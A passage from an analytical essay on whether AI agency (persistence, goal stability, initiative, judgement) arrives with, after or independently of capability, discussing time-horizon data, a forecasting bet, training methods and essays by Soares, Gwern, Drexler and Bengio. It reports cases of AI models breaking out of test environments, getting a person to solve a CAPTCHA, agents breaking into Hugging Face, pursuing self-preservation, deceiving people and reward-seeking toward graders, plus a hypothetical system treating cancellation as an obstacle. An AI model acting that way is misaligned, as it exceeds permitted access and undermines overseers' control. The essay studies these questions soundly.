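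Training data may be part of the explanation. People publish proofs without the failed attempts, and a firm's files contain the corrected payroll but little about the seven weeks of investigation behind it. A model trained to predict such text learns from many results but comparatively few records of people deciding what to work on or whether to give up. AI companies' spending is consistent with this. The podcaster Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. Companies would have less reason to buy these demonstrations if the internet already contained them. However, a shortage of examples can't be the full explanation, because reinforcement learning can work without them as long as something scores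 the model's attempts.

Long projects provide few scores. A model can attempt a short programming exercise thousands of times and get the result of an automatic test within minutes. The payroll problem took seven weeks to produce one success, and it was unclear from that success which of the clerk's many decisions had caused it. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields where results are easy to verify.

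Software offers some support for that prediction. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) forecast that by the end of 2026 models would have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the forecast was only hours or days. If models can do years of checkable work, length alone is not the obstacle, and the feedback explanation looks better than one based on task length.

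Patel emphasises learning. A model with frozen parameters doesn't retain what it learns from one day to the next unless it or its scaffold writes it down. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next small task is different too, and building a training programme for every task would cost more than it saved. A person learns such tasks from experience and a few corrections. Patel estimates that workers do a hundred of these tasks a day, so no fixed set of skills would automate even a single job.

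AI companies are spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close. Some people reply that the training will at least produce an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of it can then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem humans have worked on for most of a century. Others reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but not for the many skills that only one company needs.

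The dilemma is still too simple, because a company could sensibly sell AI with skills learned in training while developing AI that learns on the job, and many jobs might need only some of that learning. As of December 2025, Patel expected gradual progress, with human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years away.

Learning is not one of the four components of agency, but initiative and judgement both depend on it. The payroll clerk noticed the overtime figures because they knew what overtime was normal at that firm, and went to the finance director because they knew which changes the director would want to hear about. Alexander also says that a lack of memory and continuous learning could cause delay if "hackish scratchpads" can't make up for it. But poor learning supports the gate view more than the later-milestone view, because a model that can't get to know a workplace will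 struggle with the ordinary jobs there as well as with initiative.

A related difficulty is that knowledge of a particular project accumulates and becomes interconnected. A reply to *A Bear Case*, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points out that anyone who builds a company or a large program learns many facts about its people, dependencies and constraints. None of this is on the internet, so a model has to hold all of it in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Models absorb such material faster than people do over seconds or minutes, but on this argument only people keep gaining familiarity over weeks and months. This would explain why models did so well in programming contests, where each problem is self-contained, and so much worse in large existing codebases.

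The same reply distinguishes this difficulty from task length. Suppose Alice is halfway through a long task when her employer replaces her with Bob, a bright generalist new to the task. If Bob can read Alice's notes and carry on, the task is long but never requires anyone to know very much at once, and future models will probably manage it. Ruthenis answered that few real long tasks can be handed over this way, and that even when one can, the person doing it may not know that and has to judge at every step which information to keep.

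Dividing work into tasks that managers can supervise itself takes skill. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that longer projects aren't always harder to divide. Splitting a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test among several people is nearly impossible, because each action depends on everything before it. Projects of many weeks are easier to divide. A model that can keep track of a day's work might therefore do most of the labour on a project of months, if someone divides it well and notices when the division no longer makes sense. People who do that part are supplying judgement that the model may lack.

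### Ruthenis's bear case

Ruthenis offers a theory for this view in *A Bear Case*, which defines genuine agency as "remaining on-target across long inferential distances". An inferential distance is roughly the number of steps between what someone knew at the start and what they need to work out. Ruthenis thinks a language model relies on a large stock of memorised templates. Reconciling two spreadsheets fits a familiar template. But by week five the payroll problem involves two departments, a failed repair and the reasons it failed, and has become very complicated to describe in terms of familiar problems. On this theory, the model then loses track. A bigger model would lose track later because it has more templates, but it would still fail in the same way.

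Of the four components, this mainly concerns persistence and goal stability. Ruthenis's evidence was that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex, and that agents playing games got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. Ruthenis also argued that if models had the seed of agency, AutoGPT, a simple scaffold for language models from early 2023, would already have brought it out. That inference is weak because AutoGPT's failure shows at most that the models of 2023 lacked the ability, and training can create abilities that earlier models lacked.

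Along with the theory, Ruthenis forecast that models would become reliable tools for fixed kinds of task but fail outside them. By the 2030s they would be useful throughout the economy, mostly under human direction. AGI and agents with a broad scope would both require a different approach from current methods, perhaps 5 to 15 years away. Supervised tasks would therefore come before agency, but the full knowledge-work milestone would be delayed along with it.

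Ruthenis gave this view a probability of about 80%, but said that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might no longer hold. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures, which is close enough to solving mathematics that Ruthenis's remaining predictions need fresh support. The proofs do not show that the theory of agency was wrong, since a proof can require a long chain of reasoning without requiring the ability to run a department.

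### Wyeth's argument

Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, said more bluntly in July 2025 that language models were "really, really bad at agency". Wyeth thought people could reasonably argue about whether models knew and reasoned as well as an undergraduate or a graduate student, but that their weakness at "doing stuff" was far clearer. Wyeth said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had run a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have. As far as Wyeth knew, no language model had finished the children's video game Pokémon without people adapting its scaffold along the way.

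Wyeth also cited METR's comparison of time horizons across fields, which showed models years behind in the more agentic fields and improving especially slowly at self-driving. Wyeth took this to mean that models improve more slowly at tasks that require more agency. Wyeth also thought that agency as a whole would probably grow more slowly than the exponential trend in software suggested, because an agent is limited by the first thing it cannot do at all.

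Other people in the discussion doubted that these examples were about agency. Pokémon requires good vision, which models lacked, and the vending-machine model had been talked into decisions that it more or less knew were bad. Wyeth did not excuse the second failure, because an agent has to resist being fooled by other people or by its own reasoning. That seems right, and this ability belongs under judgement. The point about vision weakened the argument more. METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter because of problems such as poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. A comparison across fields therefore mixes up how well a model sees with how well it pursues a goal.

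A deeper disagreement was over whether models lacked the ability or only the practice. One participant was impressed that Claude got as far as it did in Pokémon without training on anything similar. Another said that reinforcement learning for models that use tools had worked only since late 2024, so the models of 2026 would give the first reasonable view of what it could achieve. Wyeth replied that the companies must have been trying for years, and that a general agent should cope with a game it hasn't practiced. Patel makes much the same complaint about trained-in skills. If each new kind of work needs its own training, models can keep improving at everything their developers think to train and still do badly in an unfamiliar job.

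### The bet

Wyeth was unusually willing to say what would prove him wrong. When asked for an example of competent agency, he accepted one in which an AI often completes messy software jobs that would take a skilled person a week, asking whoever assigned the job when something is unclear. He then gave a lower threshold, saying that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind.

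Wyeth had doubted for some time that horizons would get so long. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth (2025) objected that METR's trend line rested on few points and combined models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. Even taken at face value, the line reached a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Because important new ideas take people at least a month and possibly as long as a PhD, he read the line as pointing to human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. In an exchange that spring with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Wyeth said he expected the horizon to level off and was most confident that it would not grow about sixteenfold in two years.

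The two men then bet on METR's measure. People discussing the bet mentioned a threshold of eight hours by 2027, and Wyeth took the side of slower progress. For a while he seemed to be ahead. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored less than two hours in October 2025, someone, apparently Wyeth, claimed the result as a successful prediction in a comment under *tdko's Shortform* and mocked Anthropic's statement that the model could work continuously for 30 hours. A model can run that long without achieving much. By December a stronger result from an OpenAI coding model had made Wyeth trust "straight lines" more, and he wrote that he might lose.

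In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14.5 hours, according to a comment under *AI #157*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. A year earlier it had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about one hour. The horizon had grown roughly fourteenfold in one year, and Wyeth had ruled out sixteenfold growth in two. He conceded, congratulated Kokotajlo, who asked for the money to go to the charity GiveDirectly, and added a note to his old post: "It looks like I was wrong!" He now thought very short timelines more likely than not, though with a wide spread of later dates, and said he was moving to research that would yield results sooner. Kokotajlo's timelines also shortened. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

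### What the result left standing

Wyeth wrongly expected time horizons to level off soon. Ruthenis said that models were still as terrible at staying on target as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5, which was wrong at least for software. Anyone who now argues that agency comes late has to account for how much more persistent models have become.

But Wyeth's condition had been about *realistic* tasks, and METR's were tidier than most real work. Another sceptic in the spring 2025 exchange had said beforehand that the score would settle little. He could easily imagine a model passing METR's eight-hour tests by early 2027, but still expected it to fail at a day of a software engineer's actual work.

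METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use, because of gaps in the tests, formatting problems or poor general quality. METR suggested that this might help explain why developers in an earlier trial had worked more slowly with AI than without it. The models date from early 2025, so the results support the objection in principle but don't show how large the gap is now. The sceptics' more recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. A programmer commenting under *AI #149* described being alarmed by other people's accounts of new models, then returning to heavy coding with them and finding that AGI seemed further away than ever.

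The template theory is harder to assess, because its supporters have made it compatible with so many possible results. In August 2025 a commenter, apparently Ruthenis, said he would also bet on a horizon of eight hours or more by 2027. He thought a model might complete such tasks by retrieving a stored solution where a person would have to build an understanding. He expected this to stop working at some task length under a month, but he was unsure and mentioned a week, a month, more than a year and "never" as possibilities. If a model could finish a year's work by retrieval alone, researchers could never use long tasks to distinguish retrieval from agency. They would have to test the theory another way, such as by giving the model a job in a workplace whose facts and habits do not appear in any training data.

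Wyeth kept part of the argument when he looked back at his earlier model of AI progress. He admitted that he had underestimated how far reasoning models would go and had wrongly doubted that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction. He still thought that making decisions in sequence, as in Pokémon, was models' greatest weakness by far, and that agents were not very useful outside coding. But if he had to bet, he would say the weakness was temporary and came from poor perception or from what the companies had chosen to train. On this view, agency is behind knowledge work for now, but there is no reason to expect it to stay behind.

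The bet had little bearing on Patel's argument about learning. Time-horizon tasks come with instructions and require no knowledge of an employer, so a model that remembers nothing from one job to the next can still score high. Patel predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made real progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but will not have automated all knowledge work. If he is right that poor learning is the cause, it will hold back both milestones, and agency will come noticeably later than knowledge work only if managers find ways to supply the missing knowledge for each task.

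Initiative played no part in the bet either, since somebody had chosen and written every task that Opus 4.6 completed.

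## The view that agency comes with capability

Kokotajlo won the bet because models had become much better at long software tasks. Some people would say this was an improvement in agency. On their view there is no separate milestone to forecast, because nobody can make a system better at hard, long tasks without also making it better at choosing actions, keeping to an aim and recovering from setbacks.

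### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the reasoning in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was responding to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would admit it.

Suppose an AI system has the job of moving a town library into a new building by 1 September. The removal firm goes bankrupt in June. In July an engineer finds that the upper floor can't bear the weight of the shelves, and in August the council freezes spending. Soares's argument then runs as follows:

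1. Long tasks meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. The world is too large and surprising for a plan made in May to allow for the bankruptcy, the floor and the freeze.
2. A system that reliably succeeds anyway must find a new route to the same target after each obstacle. If the bankruptcy prompted it to redesign the catalogue instead, the books would never arrive.
3. A system "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle.
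4. A system that reliably succeeds at long tasks therefore wants things in this sense, and wants them more consistently as it improves.

The third step defines wanting by behaviour alone. Soares uses an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of what was going on inside it.

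Soares thinks it is almost a tautology that agency comes with capability. He argues that wanting comes in degrees and that a chess program already has some of it, since being able to win against any reply means being able to steer the board towards checkmate. A critical review posted below the essay restates the point using two people's reactions to the same fact. Language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, which relieves a person worried about AI and disappoints an investor who hopes for an AI chief executive. Companies that solve the investor's problem will therefore create the one the other person fears.

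The argument depends mostly on its second step, which fits some hard tasks better than others. One reader accepted the step for plans that have to survive surprises but doubted that it applied to design work. Proofs may be similar to design work, since a long proof has dead ends but isn't disrupted by outside events such as a supplier going bankrupt.

Other critics pointed out that a model can give good advice without wanting anything. Suppose the head librarian asks a language model what to do after each setback and follows its advice. The move succeeds, but the model has not pursued any goal from one day to the next, and it would have given equally good advice to someone trying to block the move. Soares's defenders replied that a model that wants whatever it is prompted to want would be very safe but would still want something. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay held that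 language models with the right prompts, training and scaffold already want things to some degree.

That reply works if software can ask the questions. A scaffold that prompts the model with "what now?" after every step is part of the system under the working definition of human-level agency, so the model and scaffold together would be pursuing the move. If a librarian who knows which setbacks matter has to ask the questions, the librarian is still supplying some of the agency.

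Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system need not end up wanting the target its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends. Those wants led to many descendants until people invented birth control. Similarly, a system trained on hundreds of library moves, and scored on how full the shelves were on opening day, might come to want full shelves and throw away an archive that had no shelf to go on.

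Together, the two claims predict uneven agency, with more persistence than most employees have and worse judgement about when to stop. If the council cancels the move, for example, a system that is excellent at getting round obstacles may treat the cancellation as another obstacle. The review responds that a system, like a person, can want both to finish a job and to act with integrity, and that integrity can take priority when the two conflict. That is possible, but success at long tasks doesn't guarantee it, so developers would have to train it separately.

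### Why tools turn into agents

People could in principle decline to build systems of this kind. Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and displays the result for a person to use or ignore. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to Karnofsky's proposal, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that restricting AI to tools would be unstable, because agents are more profitable and learn better.

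Gwern's economic argument is that customers want results, such as reaching their destination, rather than advice, such as good directions. Having people approve each step also slows the work down. By Amdahl's law, if a step takes a fraction $h$ of the total time and cannot be made faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times as fast. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, for example, the firm can at most double its speed. The pressure to remove the human grows as AI improves, because human checking takes up a larger share of the time. If a report takes nine hours to write and one to check, checking takes 10% of the time. If AI writes the report in six minutes, checking takes about 91%.

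People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This half of the argument mainly explains why firms will grant AI systems more permission. It also explains, less directly, why the systems' ability will grow, since a firm that wants work done without supervision will pay for training that makes this possible.

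The other half of the argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction as many patients as one of fixed size. An experimenter who can shift effort towards the hardest comparisons learns more from the same number of measurements. Gwern finds the same benefit at every level of machine learning, from choosing training data to attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input.

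This is a very broad use of the word "action." One reader, who worked in high-frequency trading, found it plausible that such choices help with training but noted that picking training examples is very far from full autonomy. Every current language model uses attention, and a model can attend very skilfully to a payroll file without checking whether the figures are right.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Knowing when not to act is a large part of judgement, though. The proof shows that an ideal agent loses nothing by having more options, but it does not show whether a real model will learn to use them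 well.

### How training produces agency

Companies did go on to turn tools into agents, in two stages. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes the first as imitation learning on internet text, in which the model learns to predict what comes next. People write a good deal of text while trying to get something done, so predicting it well involves predicting what someone with a goal will do. On a programming forum, for instance, the text after an error message is most likely to be an attempted fix. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could play the part of an agent after only this kind of training. But a model trained this way has never learned from the results of its own actions.

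The second stage is reinforcement learning. Developers place the model in an environment, which consists of a task, some tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a grader that scores the outcome. The model takes an action, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, before it gets a score. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts:

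$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If the model read the error message and tried a second fix in the two successful attempts, it becomes more likely to do so next time, without anyone having to label that behaviour as persistence.

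The formula also shows why imitation has to come first. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that acted at random would almost never finish a long task, but one that imitates people will sometimes succeed.

Developers increasingly use AI to produce the environments too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *TRACE* identifies the abilities an agent lacks by comparing its successful and failed attempts, generates an environment that rewards each missing ability, and trains the agent in these environments with GRPO. In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), one AI agent invents tasks in a two-player game with another, so that the tasks become more varied and difficult over time.

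Capability and persistence rise together partly because the same training produces both. A grader that scores finished work rewards both programming skill and carrying on after a failed test. Behaviour that doesn't affect the score is less predictable. Simulations in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggest that training can exaggerate whatever tendency a model starts with, even when that tendency doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a model can finish a task equally well by asking about an unclear instruction or by guessing. If it picked up a slight habit of guessing from the text it imitated, it might leave training with a strong one.

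### Does the skill transfer?

Agency comes with capability in general only if persistence learned in one kind of work carries over to others. Kokotajlo expects it to. In an exchange with Ruthenis about *A Bear Case*, he agreed that general-purpose, long-horizon agency was the main thing AI still needed. He thought models had probably been gaining it for several years, and that training in many different environments would teach skills that transfer.

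Ruthenis expected some transfer but thought it would produce only "fixed-horizon" agency. In his view, models that reason before answering had not learned a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time, and each new generation could only reason for somewhat longer. He predicted that agents would develop the same way, with each extension requiring steeply more computing power. Horizons have since grown much faster than his phrase "ever-so-slightly longer" implied, though fast growth on software tasks doesn't show that models have learned a method that works in every domain.

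Kokotajlo's expectation has some experimental support. DeepMind (2021) trained agents on a huge range of simulated games and found that they could succeed at games they had not encountered, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents had picked up general habits such as experimenting. In 2026 Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a model on office tasks that involved no coding. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose by 5.8 percentage points. Surge AI attributes the gain to the model learning to form the right goals, keep them stable under pressure and check its understanding of the situation against them.

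The result doesn't establish that explanation. The model might have become better at using tools or following long instructions, and Surge AI benefits commercially if its data teaches general skills. The company warns that gains from reinforcement learning can be confined to the training environment, because a model may exploit quirks of a particular grader or set of tools, so it considers transfer the right thing to measure. Still, the model gained almost six points in a field its training didn't cover, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every skill needs its own training.

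*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports similar evidence from 2025 experiments that used simple generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a related software benchmark. One would expect this correlation if the components of agency were part of capability, but also if newer models were better at everything, so it can't show that one ability produces the other.

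Newer theoretical work tries to explain when training favours general habits over narrow ones. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. Betley (2026) uses the term in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, following an earlier essay. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* states that training may favour widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more circumstances. For example, "check the result before finishing" can help in nearly every environment, unlike "the error is always in column F", which helps in one.

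*Physics of RL*, an essay from the safety lab Apollo Research, turns this into a toy model. Its starting point resembles the equation that biologists use for the spread of a type through a population. In its simplest form, for a single environment, that is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_G - s_L)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that use the general strategy, $s_G$ is the average score with it and $s_L$ is the average score with a local trick. The general strategy spreads as long as it scores higher. The toy model adds two things. Both strategies improve with practice, and learning in one environment partly carries over to others. If a fraction $c$ carries over between any two of $n$ environments, and the effects add up, learning speeds up by a factor of $1 + (n-1)c$. With 101 environments and a tenth carrying over, a general strategy learns 11 times as fast as it would in one environment.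 A trick that is useful in only one gets no such help.

In simulations, a general strategy that started out rarer needed more environments to take over, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting point. This held when the strategy gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local tricks did. The essay says readers shouldn't take the details too seriously, since the model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at one strategy doesn't help with the other. A reader also objected that the model ignores the effort a strategy takes, and that if a general strategy works only on top of each local skill, training may simply improve the local skills.

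Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, provides a more formal framework. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, call it Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with total computing held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. This is plausible because spreading attempts over more environments leaves fewer for practising the tricks of each one. With 100,000 attempts, a model gets 10,000 in each of 10 environments but only 100 in each of 1,000. In both cases, it can practise a general strategy in all 100,000.

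This supports Kokotajlo's expectation, but the general strategy that most interests van der Weij and colleagues is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. A model that relied on this strategy could be extremely persistent wherever it believed that something was scoring it, but nobody could infer from this how it would behave in an office where nothing was scoring it. Reward-seeking isn't inevitable. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, has long argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that aim at reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of reward-seeking increasing during the training of an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

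### What success at hard tasks leaves out

All of these arguments are stronger on persistence than on goal stability. Soares's second step requires a system to keep its target until the task is over, but the system could pursue the library move until September and then, on new instructions, work just as hard to move the books back. One critic compared such a system to a short-sighted employee whom a manager keeps redirecting to serve the manager's own longer-term aims.

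Initiative is a bigger gap. A chess program steers towards checkmate as well as anything can, but it never starts a game on its own. Similarly, each environment in the training described above comes with a task, so a model can earn high scores for years of simulated work without ever having to find work for itself.

Soares and Yudkowsky believe that models already show initiative. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Both models did something nobody had told them to do. But in each case an obstacle stood between the model and its assigned task, which made the obstacle hard to miss. The payroll clerk's discrepancy didn't block anything,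 since payroll would have gone out every month whether or not anyone compared the overtime figures with the timesheets.

A defender of the view can answer that "look after the payroll" is also a task, just a longer and vaguer one. A system that could keep pay correct for months would have to look for errors, because undetected errors can make pay wrong. On this reply, initiative is persistence towards a broad enough goal, and an employee needs no other kind of initiative.

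The reply works in principle, but the training is difficult. A grader can check whether a model has completed "Finish the move by 1 September", but "look after the payroll" has no end point to check. A model that has only practised the first kind of task may handle the second as Tern did, by running the payroll and waiting. Developers could plant a discrepancy in a simulated payroll office and reward models that find it unprompted. They would also have to penalise models that raise false alarms or meddle with things that were fine, which requires a grader with good judgement.

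Gwern's economic argument matters most here. If employers will pay more for a system that finds its own work, companies have a reason to build those environments, and initiative will come when they do. Kokotajlo suggested another reason to expect a short delay in a 2025 reply to Patel. He argued that once AI can do the work of the best programmers, research will speed up so much that missing abilities such as learning on the job will follow within about a year. Both arguments support a short delay between capability and agency, which means giving up the claim that there is no delay.

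## The view that agency and intelligence vary independently

Wyeth expected agency to come late and Soares expects it to come with capability, but both treat it as a result of AI progress. Other writers think it depends on what developers choose to build. On their view, a company could build a system that solves almost any problem without pursuing any goal, or one that pursues a goal persistently but understands very little. Forecasters could then infer little about a system's agency from its intelligence.

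It is doubtful that agency and intelligence vary independently in the AI systems now on sale, because the same training tends to improve both persistence and programming skill. A more defensible claim is that developers could raise one without the other. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, but a manufacturer could still build a car with a powerful engine and poor brakes.

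### Intelligence without agency

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares intelligence to physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker than she is, but stronger when he drives a forklift. If strength means what someone can get lifted, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together, and the forklift supplies most of it even though it has no desire to move anything.

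Barak thinks that generative pretrained transformers (GPTs), the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, could separate intelligence from agency, even though humans became better at choosing their own goals as they became more intelligent. Most of the computing power that went into the GPTs he describes was used for a single task, predicting how a sequence such as a piece of text continues. Many problems can be put in this form, with a question as the text and its answer as the continuation. Barak argues that a model could become arbitrarily intelligent by improving at this task and still be a generic problem-solver that serves other agents' goals.

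Barak accepts that developers can turn a GPT into an agent by further training or even with a prompt. Such an agent would get most of its intelligence from the underlying model, which many other agents could also use. He therefore expects many competing agents rather than a single dominant one, though he adds that this might not be safer. The argument weakens as developers use a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, because more of a model's ability then comes from practice at acting, and the model is less like a tool that others operate.

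Eric Drexler described advanced AI without a central agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He points out that earlier studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking about AI in terms of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract is a service, and even AI research could be one, but keeping a company profitable is an open-ended goal of the kind an agent would pursue. Companies could still sell agents, which Drexler calls "a class of service-providing products" in a line quoted on the EA Forum, but he denies that progress depends on them.

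Suppose a firm divided the payroll clerk's work among four services. At the end of each month, the first compares overtime with timesheets and lists the differences. The second looks for the cause of each difference, and the third drafts a fix and tests it on old data. The fourth sends the finance director any fix that would change someone's pay. Each service stops once it has delivered its result. Together they could do what took the clerk seven weeks, without any of them deciding that the discrepancy was worth pursuing.

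Somebody did decide that when they ordered the monthly comparison. If people have to foresee every kind of error, they are still supplying the initiative. But the firm could also buy a service that reads the month's files and lists whatever looks wrong. That task is bounded, and it covers much of what initiative means in an office. The arrangement might then match the clerk on all four components, and it would meet the working definition of human-level agency as long as nobody had to rebuild it for each new job. Under Drexler's model, a collection of services could therefore plausibly behave like an agent even though no single AI system needs to be one.

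Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to avoid building agency into AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies are increasingly trying to build agents that can plan and act across almost all the tasks humans can perform. They cite scenarios and experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had specified, such as self-preservation. As a precaution, they propose a "Scientist AI", non-agentic by design, that researchers could use to speed up science, including work on AI safety.

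A non-agentic model could also serve as a guardrail against agents that other people build anyway. For instance, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next payment would harm someone, and ordinary software would block the payment if the chance was too high. If that worked, the agent and its guardrail together would have better judgement than the agent alone. A proposal meant to steer developers away from agents could therefore supply the component those agents most lacked and bring human-level agency closer.

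If developers have a real choice, a forecast of the agency milestone is partly a forecast of their decisions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will train hard for initiative and judgement and reach the milestone in 2030, and a 40% chance that law or caution will delay it until 2040. The average is 2034, but this person doesn't expect the milestone to be reached that year. Better evidence about models' intelligence would not show which outcome to expect. The developers' choice affects what the systems are able to do, unlike a decision about what they are permitted to do.

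### The planning overhang

Agency that developers add late may be powerful from the start. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, an online essay about large language models (LLMs), starts from the premise that models could already plan and forecast better than many people, although the leading ones did not seem to pursue goals of their own. Once someone built a competent agent, it could ask those models for plans. This challenges an earlier expectation among people who worried about AI agents, that the first ones would be like people who plan badly and have little power, and would improve gradually. The term "planning overhang" comes from "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that a new kind of program could use as soon as it appeared.

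An overhang would shorten the time between the first agents that pursue goals at all and agents that do so as well as a good employee, because the necessary planning ability would already exist. It would also complicate safety research, because researchers who improved non-agentic models, perhaps by learning how they work internally, would also be improving future agents built on them.

One response is to restrict agents and encourage tools. The essay's author expects people to build agents anyway, because machine-learning researchers love making things, and suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that influential agents arrive while the overhang is still small. One reader objected that nobody can clear a path towards dangerous AI and expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another thought it foolish to give up powerful models that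 were safe because they lacked agency, especially since scaffolds could make them agent-like enough to satisfy customers. This reader compared agents to clones, which geneticists might love to make but are noticeably absent.

The overhang argument works better for planning than for judgement. An agent can ask a model how to get a delivery from a reluctant supplier. It can also ask whether to abandon the project, and might get an equally good answer, but it first has to recognise that the question has arisen. Developers have also turned successive generations of models into agents, so people have been able to watch weak agents improve, and the overhang has had less time to build up than if agents had arrived suddenly.

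### Agency ahead of judgement

Agency can also exist without intelligence, as in Dung's example of bacteria. The AI equivalent would be a system with plenty of drive and powerful tools but little sense of when to use them.

*Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) defines agency as "the initiative to act". Mollick writes that for much of the last few years, AI waited in a chat window until someone asked for something, and that even when it could work for hours, a person generally had to choose the work. He thinks this is no longer always true. His main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing security tests broke into Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and data. Like the models that Soares and Yudkowsky cite, the agents were trying to get round obstacles to tasks that OpenAI had set, so their behaviour is better evidence of persistence without judgement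 than of initiative.

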